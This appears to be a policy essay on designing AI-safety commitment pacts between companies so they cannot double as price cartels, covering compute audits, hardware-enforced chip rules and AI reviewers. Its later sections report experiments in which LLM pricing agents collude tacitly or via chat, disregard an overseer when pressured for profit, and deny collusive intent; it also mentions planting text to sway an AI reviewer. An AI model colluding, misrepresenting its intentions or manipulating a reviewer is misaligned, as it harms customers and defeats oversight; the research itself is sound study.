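Leaving prices off the form stops companies from naming a price in the pact, but the device could still punish a price cut through some other measurement that changes when a company gains customers. The designer therefore also has to limit which data the device receives and how much it can penalize a company.

A contract of this kind is a rule that assigns penalties to signals. The signals are everything the device receives, such as auditors' reports, readings from chips and messages from the members. Suppose a cartel wants to punish any member that cuts its price. Write Pr(s | cut) for the probability of signal s if a member cuts its price, Pr(s | hold) for the probability if it does not, and F(s) for the amount the member then loses. Cutting the price raises the member's expected loss by

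Σ [Pr(s | cut) − Pr(s | hold)] × F(s),

added up over all possible signals. If every signal is equally likely in both cases, the sum is zero for any choice of penalties, and the contract cannot deter the cut.

If some signals change, the cartel gets the strongest deterrent by taking the member's whole stake, S, after every signal that a price cut makes more likely, and nothing after the rest. The deterrent is D × S, where D is the sum of those increases in probability. D is 0 if price cuts don't affect the signals and 1 if the signals always show whether a member cut its price. In the earlier market example, a cartel member gained $225 million a month by secretly undercutting its rival. If a warning signal appears 90 percent of the time after undercutting and 5 percent of the time otherwise, D is 0.85, and the cartel needs a stake of about $265 million to deter undercutting. A designer can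 weaken the cartel by reducing D or S.

### What a device can punish without price data

Suppose the device receives only one figure about company A, the share of all its chips, including idle ones, that are used for capabilities research. The pact penalizes A if that share exceeds 15 percent. When A cuts its price, it gains customers and needs chips to serve them. It can switch on idle chips, which leaves the research share unchanged, or take chips away from research, which lowers the share. Neither can trigger the penalty, so this device can't be used to punish a price cut.

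A price cut cannot breach a rule that sets a minimum share of compute for customers either, but a maximum share is an output quota. If A needs 10,000 chips to serve a million subscribers, a limit of 30 percent holds it to 30 million subscribers, which is its quota in the cartel. Anyone who knows how much compute both companies use for customers can also work out the price. If A uses 450,000 chips for customers and B uses 300,000, they serve 75 million subscribers, and the price in the example is $45.

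Real companies' compute tracks their sales less closely, because some customers use far more than others and models become more efficient. If A needed a third fewer chips per subscriber, it could raise its sales from 30 to 45 million while its customer compute stayed at 30 percent. But customer compute is still a fair measure of output. Gan, for instance, models the services that customers receive as depending on computing capacity and model quality.

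The device should also take no messages from members. If A could recover its stake only after B confirmed that A had kept the pact, B could withhold confirmation because A had cut its prices. The cartel could then punish any undercutting B noticed, even though the device received no price data.

Data about the compute that serves customers is easier to keep out of the device than out of the audit. To check that research uses only 15 percent of a company's chips, an auditor has to know what the other 85 percent are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which chip monitoring starts by distinguishing the training of new models from inference, the running of existing ones. Inference for customers is an AI company's output, so a safety inspector would be collecting the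 output data a cartel needs. The paper lists leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks.

### How companies would report their compute

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Larsen and Dean describe how an AI company could produce a compute disclosure:

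1. The company logs every workload with the number of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), the type of chip, the time and the user. For research, the log includes the code and datasets. For customers, it includes the model, the amount of text processed and usually the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not keep it. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent.
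2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI systems and employees then sort the workloads into capabilities research and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research, choosing them in proportion to their compute.
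4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample is a strong check on large errors. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of its supposedly harmless research compute, 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, about 96 percent. If it had mislabelled only 2 percent, the probability would be about 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognize from the project's description that it was mislabelled.

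*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor must confirm that the chips it can inspect are doing what the company reports, and make sure there are no hidden chips. Without the second check, a company could report its own data centres accurately and do the forbidden research on compute it rents elsewhere. The auditor could be, for example, an outside evaluator whose staff already work inside some AI companies.

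Larsen and Dean accept that their basic method would fail against a determined cheater, but argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. If that means 6 percent of all a company's compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for research might be using 21 percent. The auditor then couldn't reliably distinguish adjacent levels on the form, which are 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. An error of 6 percent of the reported figure would be much less serious, since a company that reported 15 percent could be using at most 15.9 percent.

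Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large AI developers, and later move to financial statements or a dedicated regulation. They expect a company to check itself more carefully if its chief executive and board could be caught in a public lie.

### How a public figure could help a cartel

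A fortnightly disclosure that includes customer compute would also let rivals monitor each other's output. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cartel's main difficulty is catching members who secretly cut their prices. He pointed out that governments solve this problem for cartels when they open sealed bids in public, because every bidder can see who undercut the agreed price.

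In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members know the market price but not each other's output. Demand varies at random, so the price may be low because someone has cheated or only because customers are buying less. The members agree that whenever the price falls below a certain level, they will compete for a fixed period and then resume colluding. This makes cheating unprofitable, so in the model nobody cheats. But weak demand still sometimes sets off price wars, which benefit customers.

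Suppose A and B have agreed to sell 30 million subscriptions each at $60, and the price falls to $45. Either A has secretly sold 45 million, or demand has dropped so that the price is now 105 − Q dollars. B can't tell which from the price alone, but it can if A discloses the share of its chips used to serve customers. That share will have risen from 30 to 45 percent if A cheated and stayed at 30 percent if demand fell. The cartel can then punish real cheating without starting price wars when demand falls. The disclosure gives only percentages, but rivals can estimate how many chips A owns from the size of its data centres. A's list prices are already public, but the disclosure would help B detect A's private discounts to large customers.

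The figure would also let B detect cheating sooner. If B responds to cheating with a year of ordinary competition, A earns $200 million a month less than it did in the cartel, a loss of $2,400 million. Cheating gains A $225 million a month, so, ignoring interest, A must hide it for almost 11 months to come out ahead. With a report every fortnight, A would gain only a little over $100 million before B found out, so the companies would not need a commitment device to sustain the cartel.

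Denmark provides some evidence that publishing data about individual firms can raise prices. In 1993 its competition authority tried to increase competition by publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard reported in 1997 that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, and they found little sign that strong demand or a shortage of capacity was responsible. This evidence comes from one small industry, and the authority published prices instead of output.

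### Keeping the figure from rivals

The simplest remedy is to give the full disclosure only to the auditor. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential to verification. However, the public would then have to trust the auditor, and Larsen and Dean want disclosures partly so that competitors and the public can believe a company that says it is slowing down. A compromise is to publish the research share and combine all other uses into one figure. At the cap, rivals would read "15 percent research, 85 percent other" every fortnight and learn nothing about sales, or about whether the freed chips were being used to serve customers or standing idle. If A and B used the same auditor, it would hold both companies' sales data, so a separate team should handle each one's data.

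Companies could instead delay publishing the full figures. The auditor would still report breaches to the device immediately, so the delay would not weaken the safety pact. But the delay would have to be very long to disrupt a cartel. In the example, a year is enough if B threatens a one-year price war. If B threatens a two-year price war, cheating pays only if A can hide it for more than 21 months. AI companies grow so fast that figures that old would be nearly useless to the public.

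It is better for the auditor to give a pass-or-fail answer, reporting only whether A's research share was at most 15 percent. If A always complies, the answer is always yes and carries no information about its sales. A could send B a message by deliberately failing, but it would lose its stake. However, the yes-or-no answer to "Did A use at most 30 percent of its chips for customers?" is all a cartel needs to know, so the device should allow only questions from a fixed list.

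A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the research cap it could work like this:

1. For each data centre, the company publishes two coded numbers, one for its research hours and one for its total hours. The codes hide the numbers, but the company cannot change them later.
2. Anyone can combine the codes from all the data centres into codes for the company's totals, still without learning the totals.
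3. The company publishes a proof that the research total is at most 15 percent of the overall total, and any computer can check it.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the company calculated correctly from its logs, but not that the logs are accurate or cover every data centre. An inspector still has to check the logs and data centres, and could then report whether the company passed without needing a proof. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when companies don't trust anyone to see their logs, but reliable data must then come from another source, which might be the chips themselves.

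### Chips that enforce rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor. It issues signed receipts for the chip's work, which other guarantee processors can combine. For example, if three receipts record how many calculations each of three chips contributed to a model, the processors can add up the numbers and reveal only that the total was below a limit. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret key that signs the receipts and can also destroy the chip.

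The processor could also block work that breaks a rule. Petrie and colleagues suggest rules that would:

- limit the amount of computation used to train a model
- stop training if a model has not taken a required test, or has scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities
- allow a powerful model to run only with certain safeguards
- require a licence for very large training runs
- disable chips outside a permitted region

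The option closest to a safety pact is a binding commitment, in which the owner of the chips accepts a rule for a fixed period, cannot cancel it, and can prove to others that it is in force. A rule that depends on a rival's commitment is difficult to implement on the chip, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns binding some of their chips at a time, which keeps either from risking everything at once.

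*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this hardware as still conceptual. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible but expect that reaching a very high standard of security could take several years.

Such chips could not enforce a price directly. Petrie and colleagues explain that the chips can separate permitted from forbidden uses only where the computations differ, and answering a customer's question takes the same computation whether the subscription costs $45 or $60. But the guarantee processor could count the answers. A rule that stopped A's chips once they had given a month's quota of answers would enforce the cartel's output limit more firmly than any stake, because A could not serve extra customers even if it were willing to pay the penalty.

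Petrie and colleagues do not restrict which rules people can load. The original concept, by David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the paper's authors, included limits on future rules so that no update could, for instance, make chips report on their owners. The 2025 paper concludes that such limits are most likely not feasible in early versions. They would require a formal language for rules, with exact definitions of the forbidden ones, and a bottom layer of software that nobody could update. The language would have to be general enough to be useful but simple enough to analyse, which is also a difficulty in designing smart contracts.

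The companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), relies on political safeguards instead. It recommends that any agreement between states cover only genuine threats to international security, and that states write this limit into their laws. All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to sign every rule change. The paper acknowledges that if a majority could change the rules, nothing would guarantee that the rules stayed neutral, and the majority might slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state. Established AI companies could do the same to a newcomer that used different chips.

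Two of the paper's other ideas suit a purpose-limited device better. One is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. This would prevent anyone from adding an output quota later, but also prevent members from tightening a safety limit. The other is a baseline of work that the chips always allow, such as running an approved model with its safeguards. If the baseline included serving customers, no later rule could ration it. But an approved model might turn out to be dangerous, and nobody could reliably withdraw the approval.

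### The Nvidia mining limiter

Nvidia has restricted some of its graphics cards by purpose. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were competing with gamers for the cards. In February 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that software for the new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by about half. The restriction met Petrie and colleagues' condition because the mining calculation has a recognizable pattern that games lack. *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, also by Wuebbling, extended the restriction to newly made cards of three other models.

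An Nvidia spokesman said that a secure link between the card's driver, chip and built-in software prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. In mid-March Nvidia admitted that it had accidentally removed the limiter by releasing a driver that contained code for internal use. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that a later driver restored it. Mining software also partly bypassed the limiter on some later cards, recovering 70 to 80 percent of full speed within weeks, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could fully unlock some cards.

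Nvidia removed the limiter that October without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* describes a test in which the new driver raised one card's mining speed from 75 to 103 million calculations per second. Ethereum had stopped using mining by then, so the limiter served little purpose.

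The limiter lasted a little over a year against people who owned the cards and could experiment on them freely. Nvidia had not sealed the cards in tamper-proof enclosures, so better-protected hardware might last longer. But AI companies would have far more money and skill than most miners. The accident in March matters as much for a safety pact because it shows that whoever writes the updates can remove a restriction by mistake.

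The limiter protected gamers' supply and also divided Nvidia's customers into two groups. Wuebbling's first announcement introduced a separate line of chips for miners, without display outputs, and restricting the gaming cards gave miners a reason to buy the new chips.

### DVD region coding

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypts DVDs so that only licensed players can show them. DVD CCA's *CSS License Agreement*, which player manufacturers had to sign, gives its purpose as protecting films against unauthorized copying by consumers. But the system also supported region coding, which divides the world into territories and stops a player sold in one from playing discs sold in another. CITP's *Inside the DVD Procedural Specifications*, a blog post from a Princeton research centre, found that the licence included requirements to make region coding hard to defeat.

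A region lock doesn't stop someone from copying a disc within their own region. DVD CCA, the body that licenses the system, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* that the regions exist instead because films open in cinemas at different times around the world. Without regions, a studio would have to wait until the last country's cinema run had finished before selling DVDs anywhere.

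Customers complained to the European Commission that the real effect of the region lock was to keep DVDs more expensive in Europe than in the United States. Agence Europe's *Enquiry into price of DVDs and on line music* names seven film companies involved in the Commission's inquiry, including Disney, Sony and Paramount. In a speech quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service, competition commissioner Mario Monti worried that companies could use the system as a "smoke-screen" for artificially high prices. The companies replied that regions made it easier to collect royalties and reduced the risk of piracy, according to The Independent's *Brussels commissioner investigates higher price of DVDs in Europe*. The inquiry doesn't prove wrongdoing, and staggered cinema releases are a plausible reason for regions. But the lock separated the two markets whatever the motive, and manufacturers had to accept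 it to get a licence for the copy protection.

Petrie and colleagues propose a rule that disables AI chips outside a permitted region to stop smuggling. It would work much like DVD region coding, and two companies could use it to keep out of each other's territories. A safety pact between companies should therefore leave out location rules, and a government that needs them for export controls can impose them separately.

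### How large the stake can be

Limiting the stake can also keep a device from supporting a cartel. Suppose A would gain $100 million a month by breaking the safety pact and $225 million by undercutting the cartel. A stake of $120 million deters A from breaking the pact, since doing so would leave it $20 million worse off, but A would still come out $105 million ahead by undercutting the cartel.

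A $120 million limit on the stake is safe only if A has nothing else to lose by undercutting B. If A and B signed two pacts with that stake and both devices punished price cuts, A would lose $240 million by undercutting, which is more than the $225 million it would gain. The limit therefore has to apply to all their pacts together. The prospect of a price war can also make the stake large enough to deter undercutting. If A expected a short price war that would cost it $150 million, its gain from undercutting would fall to $75 million, less than the $120 million stake.

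The stake also has to match how often the device checks. A gains $225 million from a month of undercutting but only about $104 million from a fortnight, so with fortnightly checks the cartel could deter undercutting with the same $120 million stake. The safety breach would also be worth less, about $46 million, so the designer could reduce the stake to $60 million and again deter only the breach.

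Restricting the data widens the range of acceptable stakes. If the device detects a safety breach 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, the stake has to exceed 100 / 0.8 = $125 million. If its signals only weakly indicate price cuts, with D at 0.3, the cartel would need a stake of 225 / 0.3 = $750 million. Any stake between those two amounts supports the safety pact but not the cartel.

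The method fails if racing is worth more than undercutting and the device detects both equally well, because any stake large enough to enforce the safety pact is then large enough to enforce the cartel too. In the earlier example of a pact to skip research, a company that improved its model alone gained $304 million a month. A stake of $320 million would prevent that, but it would also leave A $95 million worse off if A undercut the cartel.

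Winning a race to much more powerful AI could be worth far more than a month's lead in one market. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models this for two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. A state gains by breaking the agreement if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and by the chance that the first state to break it wins, is more than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is more than about 74 percent.

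The result depends heavily on how much the parties want to win. Suppose an AI company valued winning at 3, with the same risk of catastrophe and a 75 percent chance of winning. Breaking the pact would be worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 2.025, so the stake would have to be worth slightly more than the whole benefit of keeping the pact. Undercutting raises A's earnings by only 12.5 percent while it lasts, so a stake large enough to stop such a company from racing would easily support a cartel if the device could detect price cuts.

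A designer should set a separate stake for each signal. The stake behind a cap on research share can be very large, because cutting prices never triggers the penalty. If a safety term depends on a signal that rises with sales, such as total compute in use, its stake must stay below the amount a cartel would need to deter price cuts. If a stake that small would not prevent racing, the designer should leave the term out.

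## Adding a reviewer that refuses market terms

Even with a short form, no price data and a carefully chosen stake, the device can't determine why A and B chose a 5 percent research cap instead of 15 percent. A reviewer, either a person or an AI system, can ask for their reasons and refuse proposed terms. If the only evidence for 5 percent is a short memo that A commissioned after a bad sales forecast, the reviewer should refuse the term. If an independent laboratory has just found that the newest models can evade monitoring, the 5 percent cap may be justified.

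### What powers the reviewer needs

A few large companies would propose only a few pacts a year, so human experts could read all of them. But people who deal with one industry for years can come to share its assumptions. Regulators often rotate their staff to prevent this, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), a survey of methods used against human cartels and how they might work on AI agents.

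An AI reviewer could read thousands of pages of logs and supporting documents in minutes. But the companies with the most capable models are likely to be members of the pact, and none of them should supply the reviewer. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that tunes AI agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. For a safety pact, an outside body would have to choose the model, write its instructions and run it. Members might still plant text in their documents to get the model to approve their terms. It would be safer for an AI to read everything and a human panel to decide, as long as the panel also reads a sample of the terms the AI approved.

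Reviewing terms before the companies sign stops a bad term before it does harm, but can't show how the companies will use the terms that pass. Suppose the pact lets members request extra audits, and B requests one only when A cuts its prices. Each request looks proper by itself, so only someone who sees the pattern can object. A reviewer who checks every penalty could notice it, but the reviewer's mistakes would weaken the pact. If the reviewer wrongly blocks a fifth of justified penalties, the stake has to be 25 percent larger to deter the same breach.

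The reviewer could have the power to refuse a term or only to flag it for someone else. A flag does little if the device enforces the term anyway while the authorities consider it, but a mistaken refusal could leave the companies racing. As a compromise, an AI system's refusal could stand for, say, 14 days, during which the human panel must confirm or overturn it.

Publishing the reviewer's reasons would let customers and smaller rivals challenge them, and would help honest companies write acceptable terms. It would also help a cartel rewrite a rejected term so that it passes. The reviewer could publish its decision and the main reasons, but keep its detection methods and any details of dangerous AI abilities private.

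### AI systems that refuse illegal instructions

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should be designed to obey the law. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. People already use computers to commit crimes and other legal wrongs, and capable agents could increasingly take such actions themselves. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that before governments give agents official power, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

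A law-following reviewer would refuse to approve a price-fixing term whatever the members told it. The companies' own AI agents could also help if they were designed to follow the law. Cartels need someone to set the agreed prices and watch for cheating, and if a company's agents refused, its managers would have to do it themselves.

The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. A duty to refuse unlawful terms would be useful only if the reviewer could recognise them. Someone else would also have to answer for the reviewer's mistakes, since an AI system has no money of its own to pay a fine.

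*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to agreements between states. Agents would follow their instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The article presents this as a new commitment mechanism for states, which may find it hard to accept the monitoring that AI agreements require. Companies could also run their research with agents that refuse to exceed the pact's limit. An auditor would still have to check that no company had replaced its agents.

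A treaty-following agent is a general-purpose commitment device. If the treaty divided the world's customers between two companies, the agent would follow those terms too. The agent therefore needs a second rule that puts competition law above the treaty.

The reviewer has to check both that a term is lawful and that it serves the pact's stated purpose. Even a reviewer that knew the law perfectly would need the second check, because some lawful terms are not safety terms. For example, two companies can lawfully agree to share the cost of a staff canteen.

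### What to do when the law is unsettled

An AI system that refuses illegal instructions works best when the law is clear, as it is for a plain agreement on prices, but the law on safety agreements between competitors is unsettled. A reviewer that refuses every term that might be unlawful will block nearly all safety pacts. If it instead allows every term that is probably lawful, it will approve a research cap even when it estimates a 40 percent chance that a court would find the cap unlawful. Companies will then hire lawyers to argue that each doubtful term is just over 50 percent likely to be lawful.

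The reviewer could instead pass the question to a public body, such as the US Justice Department, whose answer carries more weight. Meanwhile, the device could enforce the pact but hold any forfeited stake until a court rules. This weakens the deterrent, because a company that breaks the pact has a 40 percent chance of getting its stake back. In the earlier example, a company gained $304 million a month by improving its model alone. To deter that, the stake must exceed $304 million / 0.6, or about $507 million.

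Holding the stake protects the company but not its customers. If the court eventually found the cap unlawful, customers would already have gone months without better models. An AI reviewer should therefore report its doubt and let a public body decide who bears the risk until the court rules.

### How often a flag is right

An accurate reviewer can still be wrong about most of the terms it flags. Suppose a device open to many companies receives 1,000 proposed terms, of which 20 hide a market purpose. The reviewer catches 90 percent of the hidden market terms and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It stops 18 market terms, misses 2, and flags 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 flags, about 27 percent, are correct.

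The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common market terms are. If 200 of the 1,000 terms had a hidden market purpose, the same reviewer would flag 180 of them and 40 of the other 800, so about 82 percent of its flags would be correct.

A cartel might make the reviewer less accurate by disguising its terms, for example by copying the wording of an approved pact or paying for a respectable study of the risk. If the reviewer then catches only 50 percent of market terms, it misses 10 instead of 2. It could respond by flagging anything slightly suspicious, but then it would flag many more innocent terms. The last row of the table shows the result if it has to flag 30 percent of innocent terms to catch 90 percent of market terms again.

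| | Market terms stopped | Market terms missed | Innocent terms flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special disguise | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Disguised terms, same standard | 10 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Disguised terms, stricter standard | 18 | 2 | 294 | 6% |

A second reviewer would reduce the false alarms. If a human panel with the same error rates examined the 67 flags in the first row, it would on average uphold 16.2 of the 18 correct ones and about 2.5 of the 49 mistaken ones. About 87 percent of the final refusals would be right, although the device would let through nearly 4 market terms instead of 2. This assumes that the panel and the AI system make unrelated mistakes. The panel would add little if the same respectable-looking study misled both.

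A cartel can also rewrite a refused term and submit it again. If each version has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the cartel has a better-than-even chance of getting one through within seven attempts. The device should limit resubmissions, and the reviewer should see all of a group's earlier drafts. The AI reviewer should not be a model that anyone can download, because a cartel could then test thousands of drafts in private and submit only one that passed.

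### Experiments on collusion by language models

AI systems might become colluders as well as reviewers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers and told them to maximise long-run profit. In each of 300 periods, the agents set their prices at the same time, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They could write notes to themselves for the next period, but could communicate with each other only through their prices.

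In this simulated market, each unit costs $1 to supply. The competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about $1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first told the agents not to do anything that undermined profitability, while the second reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Both typically led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

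The agents' notes suggest why. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and ran it again. The agent then charged substantially more than it had the first time. Notes about undercutting had the opposite effect. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

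When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. A reviewer therefore learns little by asking a pricing agent about its intentions. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models and concluded that reading the agent's reasoning is not enough either.

Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although they were told only to maximise profit. One agent proposed that every seller ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut. A reviewer could easily recognise and refuse a term like that.

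### Testing rules and monitoring as remedies

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with an AI overseer much like a reviewer. Five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers could message each other. In some sessions the overseer scored these messages for collusion, and the sellers' instructions warned that colluders would lose their licences. If the overseer gave its highest score, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time from then on.

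Oversight reduced the average price from $90.52 to $86.24. In other sessions, the sellers' chief executive also sent them a message threatening to shut them down if they did not keep healthy profit margins. Oversight then made almost no difference to the average price, which was $96.26 without it and $96.16 with it. Both threats existed only as text in the agents' instructions, and a real penalty might have worked better. But a company under pressure for profits may well give its agents instructions like the chief executive's.

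Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with a penalty and with a new competitor. The experiment used the same market as Fish and colleagues, but with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Garra measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the instructions that stressed profitability, the results were:

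- With no remedy, the index was 0.569.
- With a warning that the market was monitored, it was 0.242.
- With a penalty for charging above the competitive price, it was 0.080.
- With a third seller that chose its prices at random around the old competitive price, it was −0.367. The index here uses a lower competitive price to allow for the extra seller.

The penalty grew with each seller's accumulated overcharging and with an estimated chance of detection, which rose with the average price. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. Garra ran each condition just seven times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it makes sense that losing money had more effect than a warning.

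The penalty also required someone to observe prices and know the competitive price. A device limited to safety purposes should do neither, so the penalty suits a competition authority better. A new seller doesn't need this data, which is another reason for a safety pact to let new sellers enter.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines which markets are most at risk. Two agents based on a DeepSeek model and told to value future profit charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10 percent when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Three sellers charged 36 percent more, four charged 11 percent more, and five charged 3 percent more. An industry with four leading companies is therefore near the point where collusion became difficult in this experiment.

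Pairing a large model with a smaller one left the increase at 21 percent, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's prices. But collusion nearly disappeared when a language model competed against a simpler program that learned by trial and error. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that mixing different language models does not reliably disrupt collusion. Requiring competitors to use different models might therefore do little to prevent collusion.

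Telling agents not to collude greatly lowered their prices. Two GPT-5-mini agents charged 57 percent more than the competitive price without this instruction and 29 percent less with it. Keppo and colleagues doubt that requiring the instruction is practical, since firms may not want to give it and an authority may be unable to check whether they have.

### Collusion without a term to refuse

The agents that Fish and colleagues studied never proposed a price to each other. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to a cut. A reviewer of contract terms can't stop it because there is no term to refuse. Two AI companies could sign a safety pact with no market terms and let their pricing agents independently arrive at $60 a month.

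A law-following agent might not stop it either. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements, and that courts usually want evidence that the sellers communicated. A seller that keeps its price high only because it expects its rivals to do so has not made an agreement, so an agent could obey section 1 and still charge what a cartel would. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1988 that such pricing was undesirable but that courts had almost no workable remedy, because they could hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors would react. Another US law, the Federal Trade Commission Act, is broader.

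The reviewer can at least refuse safety terms that would make tacit collusion easier, such as a requirement that each company publish every two weeks how much compute it uses to serve customers. The reviewer has to judge such a term by its likely effects, since the companies might have proposed it without thinking about prices.

### The boundary between cooperation and collusion

Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of distinguishing beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion. Monitoring can punish useful cooperation if it is too strict and miss harmful collusion if it is too lax. The right balance depends on the setting, so they suggest comparing behaviour with what competition would normally look like in that field. In a new field, nobody may know what normal competition looks like.

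Suppose four AI companies each cut research from 64 to 15 percent of their compute. To judge whether this is a safety measure or a cartel, a reviewer would want to know how much research they would have done without the pact and how dangerous the results would have been. The companies know most about the first question and have a stake in both answers. An independent laboratory can help with the second, but its estimate will be uncertain.

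Similar behaviour doesn't even prove that companies are coordinating. If the price of chips rises, they may all raise their prices in the same week. Pricing agents built on the same model may also respond alike to the same news because they had the same training. Idowu and colleagues warn that an overseer can mistake this kind of correlation for coordination.

Their analysis is conceptual and does not test a way to draw the boundary. The safety device can partly address this by requiring features that a safety pact needs and a cartel would rather avoid, such as independent tests, a short expiry date and freedom for each company to release a model once it passes. A reviewer can check for these features without determining the companies' motives. A cartel might still accept them if the profits were high enough, so somebody also has to monitor the market after the pact begins.

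### Screening prices and auditing suspects

A cartel screen is a statistical test for patterns that are more common when sellers collude. The simplest screen tests for a rise in price that costs and demand do not explain. A variance screen tests for prices that have become unusually stable, since cartel members may stick to an agreed price instead of responding to every small market change.

Suppose the monthly price of an AI service is $38, $43, $40, $36, $44 and $39 over six months, then $60, $60, $61, $60, $59 and $60 over the next six. The average has risen from $40 to $60. The standard deviation, a measure of how far prices typically lie from their average, has fallen from about 7 percent of the average to 1 percent. Both changes suggest collusion but don't prove it. Subscription prices often stay the same for months even when sellers compete, so a variance screen would work better on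 the prices that large customers negotiate. A cartel that knew about the screen could also vary its prices slightly to avoid detection.

The safety pact's expected effect on price provides another test. In the earlier example of two companies short of compute, a cap on research freed enough chips to reduce the price from $70 to $40. If the price stays near $70 and the freed chips stand idle, an authority should ask why. The companies may have a good reason, such as the chips being unsuitable for serving customers.

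The authority uses a screen to decide where to look, then audits the suspects' records. Idowu and colleagues recommend adding random audits, because companies or agents that can predict an inspection may behave well only while it lasts. They also suggest replaying an AI agent's past decisions under altered conditions, which investigators can't do with a human sales manager.

Such a replay could reveal a threat that the agent never had to carry out. Suppose an auditor resets a pricing agent in the market that Fish and colleagues used, and tells it that its rival has cut its price to the competitive level of $1.47. The agent would earn the most in that period, about $22.30, by also charging about $1.47. At $1.20, it would earn only about $14.50. Dorner treats such costly punishment as relatively strong evidence of an attempt at tacit collusion, because a seller gives up profit now only if it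 expects to influence its rival later. The auditor would have to repeat the test, since an agent might also choose $1.20 as an experiment.

### Rewarding the first member to confess

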